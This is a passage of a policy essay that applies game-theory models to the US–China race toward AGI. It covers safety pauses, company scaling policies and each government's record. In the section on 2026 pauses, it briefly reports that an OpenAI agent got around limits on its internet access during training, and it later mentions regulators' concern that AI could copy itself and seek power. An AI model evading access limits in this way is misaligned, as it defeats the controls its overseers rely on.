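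Many safety measures would slow a country down much less than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in 2025 that America had ten times China's computing power, an advantage worth one to two years, and argued that safety rules would affect the race so little that it was unclear whether they would help or hurt. That is plausible for testing and reporting requirements, but it does not show that the United States could stop for six months without losing its lead, particularly since its advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year in models.

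### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* shows mathematically how a lead could let a team take more precautions. Each team in the model has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, which is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

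Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The earlier example, which counted domination as half as bad as loss of control, corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Staying behind is at least as good for the follower if

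*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If Δ is less than *e*, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader chooses complete safety, and the probability of disaster is zero.

With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%. At a lead of 1, the leader has no reason to take risks, because the follower could not overtake it even if the leader took every precaution and the follower took none. So in the model, a long lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner argues.

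Lower enmity has a similar effect. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80% with the small lead and zero with the large one. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in the calculation above, because the leader has to be just fast enough to discourage the follower. If a government doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but frightens its rival enough to raise the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the government's safety level stays at 0.4.

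A public campaign for a larger American lead could have this effect. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The article also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power. Newspaper editorials are a poor measure of how a government would weigh disaster against defeat, but they show that Beijing did not see the proposed lead as a safety measure.

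### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

The paper also averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when *µ* is 2, which means that capability matters fairly strongly compared with cutting precautions.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
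|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, a small cut in precautions is unlikely to decide the race, because a rival could be far ahead or far behind. But if two teams know they are close, a small cut by either could decide it. Knowing about a large lead can make a race safer. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a quarter of races have a lead of at least 1, and the leader then takes full precautions. But there are enough close races to raise the average risk to 42%.

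Information about rivals can sometimes reduce the danger. If enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

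Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited the question in 2024 in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the older model the team with the highest score always wins, but theirs allows for luck, so a slightly better team is only somewhat more likely to win. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can then race less hard, while rivals who learn that they are close cut precautions. They find that revealing everyone's capabilities is usually safer than letting each side know only its own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. An intelligence explosion might be such an exception, since whoever started first could quickly get too far ahead to catch.

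Whether Washington and Beijing should tell each other more about their AI depends on how close the race is and how much a small lead matters. Openness might calm them if both believed that the United States was two years ahead, but it could alarm them if they discovered that they were two weeks apart.

The model leaves out much of what people mean by racing. It fixes each team's capability in advance, so a state cannot gain a lead by spending more on research. If both states spent more and their capabilities rose equally, the gap Δ between them would not change and neither state would be safer. In the model, the teams also know exactly how much each precaution reduces the danger. A real government could have a long lead and still take too few precautions because it underestimated the danger.

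### Pauses and policies in 2026

Most of the evidence about whether those ahead in the race use their lead to work on safety comes from companies. It is only indirect evidence about states, since a company that falls behind may lose its customers but does not have to fear conquest.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the model predicts for a team with a rival just behind it. Under the new policy, competition can prevent a pause when one is most needed.

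Even so, companies without long leads did pause that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

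These companies showed more restraint than the model predicts for such close competitors. Perhaps the incidents convinced them that the danger was greater than they had thought, or they feared how regulators and customers would react to another. But they acted after things had gone wrong, and some of the pauses were brief. A two-week pause would use only about 7% of a 6.5-month lead over China, even if China kept advancing at full speed. A six-month halt before any accident would test their restraint much more, because it could use almost all of that lead.

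Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei is describing his own company, and he concedes that while leading makes it easier to persuade other companies to adopt good practices, it also accelerates the whole field.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) is wary of leaving the decision to companies. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slows everyone can benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to the proposal, although by his account their companies were not in front. Their response is slight evidence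 against a purely selfish explanation, though praising a proposal is easy. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by IFP, an American think tank.

President Trump's response is the most direct evidence of how a state treats its lead. KNBA reports that on September 14 he called efforts to get his administration to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Kumari adds that he stressed that America was ahead and had to stay there. He was therefore treating the lead as something to protect, rather than as a chance to slow down. One president's public statements do not prove what he or a successor would do after a serious accident, but they are a reason to doubt that a government will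 slow down simply because it is ahead.

### When a lead would be spent

Before a government can use a lead to slow down, it has to decide how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to feel comfortable slowing down, and none seemed to have a clear answer. The policies they favored implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely anxiety about China, which new evidence of an American lead does little to relieve. If the lead that officials require grows whenever the actual lead grows, they will never use it to slow down.

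A government could guard against this by committing to a rule in advance. It might decide, for example, that once AI does half of the research at any leading company, every company must stop training more capable models for three months, provided the country is at least six months ahead on an agreed measure. Officials could still break the commitment, but they would have to do so openly. Without such a rule, they would have to recognize the critical moment as it happened, while their most optimistic advisers told them it was still some way off.

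Somebody also needs the power to make all the companies stop. America's lead over China doesn't give OpenAI time to slow down if Anthropic can overtake it within weeks. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and by November he was proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. A president who opposes slowing down can therefore prevent the country from using its lead to slow down, even if every company would like to.

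The leading state would also have to keep its most advanced model secure during the pause, because theft could end its lead. Researchers would need experiments they could finish in that time. Six months would be valuable if they already had promising methods to test, but much less so if they had no idea how to control the system.

A state that races to catch up reduces the leader's margin for safety long before it gains any margin of its own. In the two-team model with an enmity of 1, a follower that closes the gap from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 90%, even though the same team still wins. An official in Beijing who feared an American loss of control would thus have a safety reason not to catch up. But holding back would mean trusting Washington to use the extra time for safety and not to use its lead against China afterward.

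## When a state gains by racing and when by holding back

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that every team is already racing and chooses only how many precautions to take, but a government first has to decide whether to race at all. People who think it must race often say that everyone would like to stop but nobody can, because the other side would carry on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, replied that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, points out that such arguments assume it is one. Who is right depends on how a state ranks four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone.

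### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a value to show how supporters of racing see the situation. The first number in each cell is the value to the state and the second is the value to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The state therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a state that fully trusted its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

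Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture and change two of the values. They think racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, so they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which each state still prefers to the 0 it would get by holding back alone. They also doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. That equals the value of mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

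Even with the tie, a state with any doubt about its rival should still race, because with these values racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Trust can make a difference only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If a mutual race is so dangerous that a state would rather be dominated, it should hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their numbers.

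### The trust game

Katzke and Futerman think that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. Their values give a trust game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects its rival to race still races, since racing is worth 1 to it and holding back is worth 0. If it expects restraint, it prefers to hold back too, since that is worth 10 and racing is worth 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The printed table fits the explanation given with it only if the column player's value comes first in each cell.

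The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game if we assume that a state racing alone would regret it. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would, because it would risk attack, loss of control and tyranny at home even if no other state raced. Someone who expects the United States to avoid all three dangers has good reason to reject the trust game as a model of the race.

With the values above, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one-ninth, about 11%. If that chance is *r*, holding back is worth 10*r*, and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Katzke and Futerman accordingly argue that inspections would not have to be anywhere near perfect.

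That conclusion depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. Their table describes a trust game that requires hardly any trust, because holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race. Yet they describe being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, *r* would have to be above 58% for a state to hold back. Their other example is also a trust game but requires even more trust. In it, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one.

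### When the danger decides which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same race can be either game. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

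Against a cautious rival, accelerating changes a country's expected payoff by

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so the first part is 2. If *c* is 1, a country gains 1 by accelerating, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, a country loses 1 by accelerating, and they are in a trust game (which the report calls a coordination game).

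If the rival accelerates, however, both countries suffer the loss *c* either way, so a country gains 2 by accelerating whether *c* is 1 or 1,000. Greater danger can make mutual restraint stable in this model, but a mutual race remains stable however great the danger, so two frightened governments could still race because each expected the other to.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in each of which AGI might or might not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If they commit to a pace at the start, restraint is stable when

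[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g*,

where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and *g* is how much more a country earns per round under mutual caution than by accelerating alone. In the example with *c* at 1, *g* has to exceed only 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but it has to exceed 1 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is thus harder to maintain when AGI looks close. It also requires caution to pay better than acceleration in the meantime, and companies that hurry to release new models presumably expect the opposite.

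Countries that can change pace between rounds can also each threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works only if they can detect acceleration and care enough about later rounds. It fails if they know which round will be the last, because nothing deters them from accelerating in that round. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

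Repeating the game can make competition worse, as it does in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike also make competition worse. Only adding cumulative dangers such as misalignment and misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

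### How bad losing control has to be

The countries in the RAND model are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint from May 2026, adds a frontrunner and a laggard, who race toward superintelligence rather than AGI. It uses five quantities:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead, with 0 for a tie.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that wins safely gets 1, and if its rival wins safely it gets 1 − *W*.
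- *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win of 1. Both states pay it.
- *s* is the winner's chance of keeping control, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations somebody always builds it, and σ determines how far luck can outweigh capability and speed.

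A state's expected value is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*s′* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*) × *C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *s′* its rival's. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*k*, where *k* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

If two states are tied, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, either can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the other holds back. The table shows what each outcome is then worth to a state at three levels of harm from losing control.

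| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1 and a trust game when *C* is 4. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, a result that is impossible in the RAND model. The game changes type when *C* is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

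For states that are not tied, the paper derives four thresholds. Each is the lowest *C* at which a state would pause.

| | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | *W*(1 − e^(−*k*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(e^*k* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| Laggard | *W*(1 − e^(−*k*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(e^*k* − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

The laggard's thresholds are higher because it has less to lose. It will probably be beaten if it pauses, whereas a frontrunner risks a probable victory by racing. With the same values of *W*, *s* and σ as before, the outcome depends on the lead as follows.

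| Lead Δ | Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Low *C* | Middle range of *C* | High *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6, both race | 1.6 to 8.9, trust game | Above 8.9, both pause |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8, both race | 2.8 to 4.3, trust game | Above 4.3, both pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4, both race | 1.4 to 3.6, only the laggard races | Above 3.6, both pause |
| 0.3 | 95% | Below 3.9, only the laggard races | None | Above 3.9, both pause |

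The paper calls these four cases "worlds". In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, the states play the trust game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, and in Safe Harmony, both pause.

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, is the most surprising of these. At a lead of 0.3, racing against a pausing frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, which it thinks is worth a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. The frontrunner expects this and still pauses, because pausing gives it an 82% chance of a safe win with about a 3% chance of catastrophe, compared with 81% and 15% if it raced. So a frontrunner can correctly expect its rival to race and still do better by pausing, although pausing raises its chance of being dominated from 4% to 15.5%.

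A lead of 0.3 is large, twice the 0.15 that a state gains on the same scale by skipping precautions. If racing saved six months, the frontrunner would need to be a year ahead to have that lead. The estimated American lead of six or seven months would be about half that.

States also race less when losing is less terrible or luck matters more. For tied states, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a state's chance of winning less when luck matters more.

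A "pause" in this model means that somebody still builds superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk of losing control. When two tied states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of being dominated. A lasting ban would remove that risk, so the model may understate how attractive such a ban would be. But it overstates the benefit of a temporary pause if researchers would not solve the control problem before the pause ended.

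### What the 15% figure does

The 15% risk from racing is the least well-supported number in the model. The paper cites surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad. An older group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Fifteen percent lies within this range, but the paper does not derive it by calculation. The surveys also asked about advanced AI in general, while the model needs an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing.

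The risk figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model assumes that this gain is proportional to the safety the state gives up. The table shows how the two thresholds for tied states change with the risk. In the middle column, the gain in speed changes with the risk, as in the paper. In the last column, racing improves the odds of winning as much at every level of risk as it does at 15%.

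| Risk of losing control if a racer wins | Thresholds if speed changes too | Thresholds if speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

If racing brings the same speed with less danger, states will race even when losing control would be very costly. At a 5% risk, a state would pause against a racing rival only if *C* were above 32. If greater danger also brings greater speed, two states that trust each other pause more readily, but a state facing a racer finds it harder to pause because the racer is so fast. The four outcomes do not depend on the 15%, but the values of *C* at which states move between them do.

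*C* is also hard to estimate. When *W* is 1, *C* is the drop in value from domination to lost control divided by the drop from victory to domination. In the earlier example, domination was half as bad as lost control, so the two drops are equal, *C* is 1, and two tied states would race. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a hundred times worse than losing to a rival would put *C* near 100 and favor pausing in every version in the table.

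*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that governments' estimates of the cost are rising. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, polls showing public concern, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI than before. But governments sacrifice much less by signing a declaration than by giving up a lead. *C* is also a ratio, so it will not change if leaders' hopes for superintelligence grow as fast as their fears.

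### A catastrophe that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It considers the moment at which either of two states could deploy an AGI that might not be safe. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the follower's share of its value. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are

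(1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I* for the leader, and

*S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* for the follower.

Suppose *V* is 5, π is 80%, *D* is 20, *I* is 1 and the follower gets no share. The leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 4, so deploying is a bad bet but still better than letting the rival deploy. If *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 17 and the follower 20. The difference is still 3 because the term containing *D* is the same for both.

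A state therefore deploys whenever *V* is above *I* / [(1 − 2*S*) × π], which is 1.25 in this example. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] / [(1 − *S*) × π], which is 6.25 when *D* is 20 and 26.25 when *D* is 100. The paper calls the range between the first threshold and the second the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

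As the catastrophe gets worse, the region's upper limit rises, so deployment does more harm than good over a wider range of values. The lower limit remains 1.25 because a greater *D* doesn't make either state more eager to deploy.

Greater danger does encourage deployment if a state believes it is more careful than its rival. The paper adds a "saviour premium" equal to *D* times the difference between the two states' chances of success. If a state gives itself an 80% chance of an aligned AGI and its rival 70%, and *D* is 20, the premium is 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from deploying first. Both states can reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being more careful.

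A short version of the argument from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that states will race because they see certain defeat as worse than a probable catastrophe. In the model, states can race without this belief. In the example, the follower loses only the prize if it is defeated, but loses 20 or 100 in a catastrophe. It still deploys because waiting would not protect it from the catastrophe.

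Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy prematurely. With *D* at 20, the paper's formula implies that guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the value would stop premature deployment, even counting the harm to both states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* likewise finds that restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. However, a promise to share would be as hard to enforce as the one Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make to China.

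### Why the models disagree

A state gains by racing if the increase in its chance of winning the prize is worth more than the danger its racing adds. That danger is the increase in the shared risk of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do. If racing adds no risk, the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect whether the state gains by racing.

| Model | Danger a state adds by racing if its rival holds back | Danger it adds if its rival races |
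|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | All of *c* | None |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, tied states | A 12-point increase in the chance of catastrophe | A 3-point increase |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Does not arise | None |

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a state that pauses has some chance of beating a racing rival and building a safe system instead of a dangerous one. Pausing reduces the shared risk from 15% to 12%, so the state will pause if *C* is high enough. In the suicide-region model, the rival deploys the same system with the same chance of failure, so pausing does not reduce the risk.

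*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes its disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries should start to accelerate, while the paper considers what countries should do when the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. The two models agree on that narrower question, because *c* also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival accelerates. The paper also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment, the leader could wait until its own system was safe enough.

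However, even a small improvement in the rival's safety can prevent full cancellation. Suppose that when one state steps back, its rival feels less pressure, tests its system for longer and raises its chance of success from 80% to 85%. With *D* at 20, a state would then deploy only if the AGI were worth more than 2.5, twice the previous threshold. With *D* at 100, the threshold would be 7.5, so a worse catastrophe would do more to deter deployment.

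One state's restraint may reduce the shared risk, since an American slowdown would probably delay China too, and Chinese restraint would leave the United States more room for precautions. Both effects are likely to be greater years before AGI than in the last weeks, when each state may have a finished system and the rival's choice may no longer depend on what the other does. The case for restraint is therefore stronger when a government is deciding whether to start a crash program than when it is deciding whether to switch on the finished system.

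Both models also stop when one state has built its system, so they leave out a further benefit of restraint. If two states each built a system with an independent 15% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 28%. If one state held back while its rival went ahead, the chance would be 15%.

### What two-player games leave out

Restraint in a trust game would be harder with more states, because one racer may be enough to make the others race. If a state had five rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is only 59%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also predicts that additional players would narrow the range of conditions in which a pause is stable. Treating the United States and China as the only players is reasonable for now, since few others have the necessary chips and researchers, but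 it may not be for a race that lasts 20 years.

It is also unrealistic to assume that governments choose only once and at the same time. They can slow down a little, see what their rival does and then decide again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* suggests that in a longer game it might be best to pause until further safety work would bring less benefit than overtaking the rival. A government could also continue development with more precautions, as in the Armstrong model, instead of choosing between a full pause and a 15% risk.

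The assumption that both sides agree about the danger may matter most. Suppose Washington and Beijing are tied, and one of them puts *C* at 4 while the other puts it at 1. The government with the lower estimate will race whatever the other does, and that is enough to start the race. The other would have preferred mutual restraint, but it will race too, because it would pause against a racing rival only if it put *C* above 8.9. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits, and they note that their model leaves out private information.

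Each model also treats a country as one person with one set of preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* notes that an American administration has to win an election every four years, so it may prefer a policy that looks strong now to one that is safer over ten years. President Trump and the heads of several American AI companies disagree about slowing down, so it is not obvious whose values should represent the United States in the payoff table.

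## Whether the rival is racing, and whether alarm makes it race

The models of racing and holding back assume that both states want AGI. Whether the United States and China both do matters to two premises. The first is that a rival may reach military-grade AGI before anyone else. This could be true even if the rival never raced, because its companies might build AGI to make money and its army might then adopt it. The second is that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. This is a much stronger claim, and only the case for racing needs it.

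### What a race would look like

According to a Lowy Institute column, the race metaphor is unsatisfactory for AI because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Competition over AGI would have these only if AGI gave one country a decisive advantage. Otherwise it would be like competition over cars or medicines, which no one expects a country to win for good.

A state racing to AGI would behave differently from one that simply wanted a strong AI industry. It would put speed ahead of its other aims, including safety and exports. It would spend, or direct others to spend, well more than investors expected to earn back. It would hide its progress and guard its models, chips and researchers. The Manhattan Project met all these conditions. The Apollo program was expensive and hurried but mostly public, so a lack of secrecy does not rule out a race.

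In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still did not see in AI development the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

### The American record

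In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But most of the money has come from companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* calculated in 2025 that five companies were together spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on datacenters. By comparison, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

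Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began classified exercises to prepare for the arrival of AGI. In them, officials played out American and Chinese moves against each other.

The Trump administration has talked more about racing and less about AGI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. The plan does not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of superhuman AI, though it asks agencies to prioritize research on making AI more controllable. Dean Ball, who worked on it, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. Much of the plan concerns energy, chip factories, deregulation and the spread of American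 systems abroad. David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack," and a country could win that contest for market share without building AGI.

In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that two months later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) adds that he rejected international regulation while conceding that the technology had "some bad elements." His claim to lead in superintelligence was less specific than it sounds, because his administration has used "super intelligence" since September to mean AI of every kind.

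American policy on chips has been uneven. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. A month later it withdrew a Biden-era rule governing chip sales worldwide, and it later allowed Nvidia to ship the highly capable H200 to China under conditions. On November 15, 2026, it tightened controls again with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through datacenters in third countries, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing, since a state that put AGI above everything else would be unlikely to sell its rival one of the main ingredients.

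Talk of a race also extends beyond one president. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." So a change of government might alter American policy without ending the rhetoric.

### The Chinese record

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its later plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. But Business Standard's *Beyond AI* shows that AGI is one of many technologies in the plan, which also covers AI agents, robots, quantum technology, nuclear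 fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI," so the plan may commit China to even less than the English translation suggests.

Guidelines that China's Communist Party and cabinet issued in October 2026 are mixed evidence on whether China is racing. According to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, they call for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, and they invoke a "new nationwide system," in which the state concentrates resources on chosen technologies. They also warn officials against blind investment and threaten to hold them accountable for major losses, which would suit a crash program poorly. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work, and officials who feared punishment for waste would be unlikely to do that.

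President Xi Jinping has described AI in similar terms. In his July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and gave no country permanent control over the others. He also said that AI must always remain under human control and urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

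Chinese regulators had publicly raised the risk of losing control of AI before then. A safety framework published under the Cyberspace Administration of China in September 2024 did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A longer version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report.

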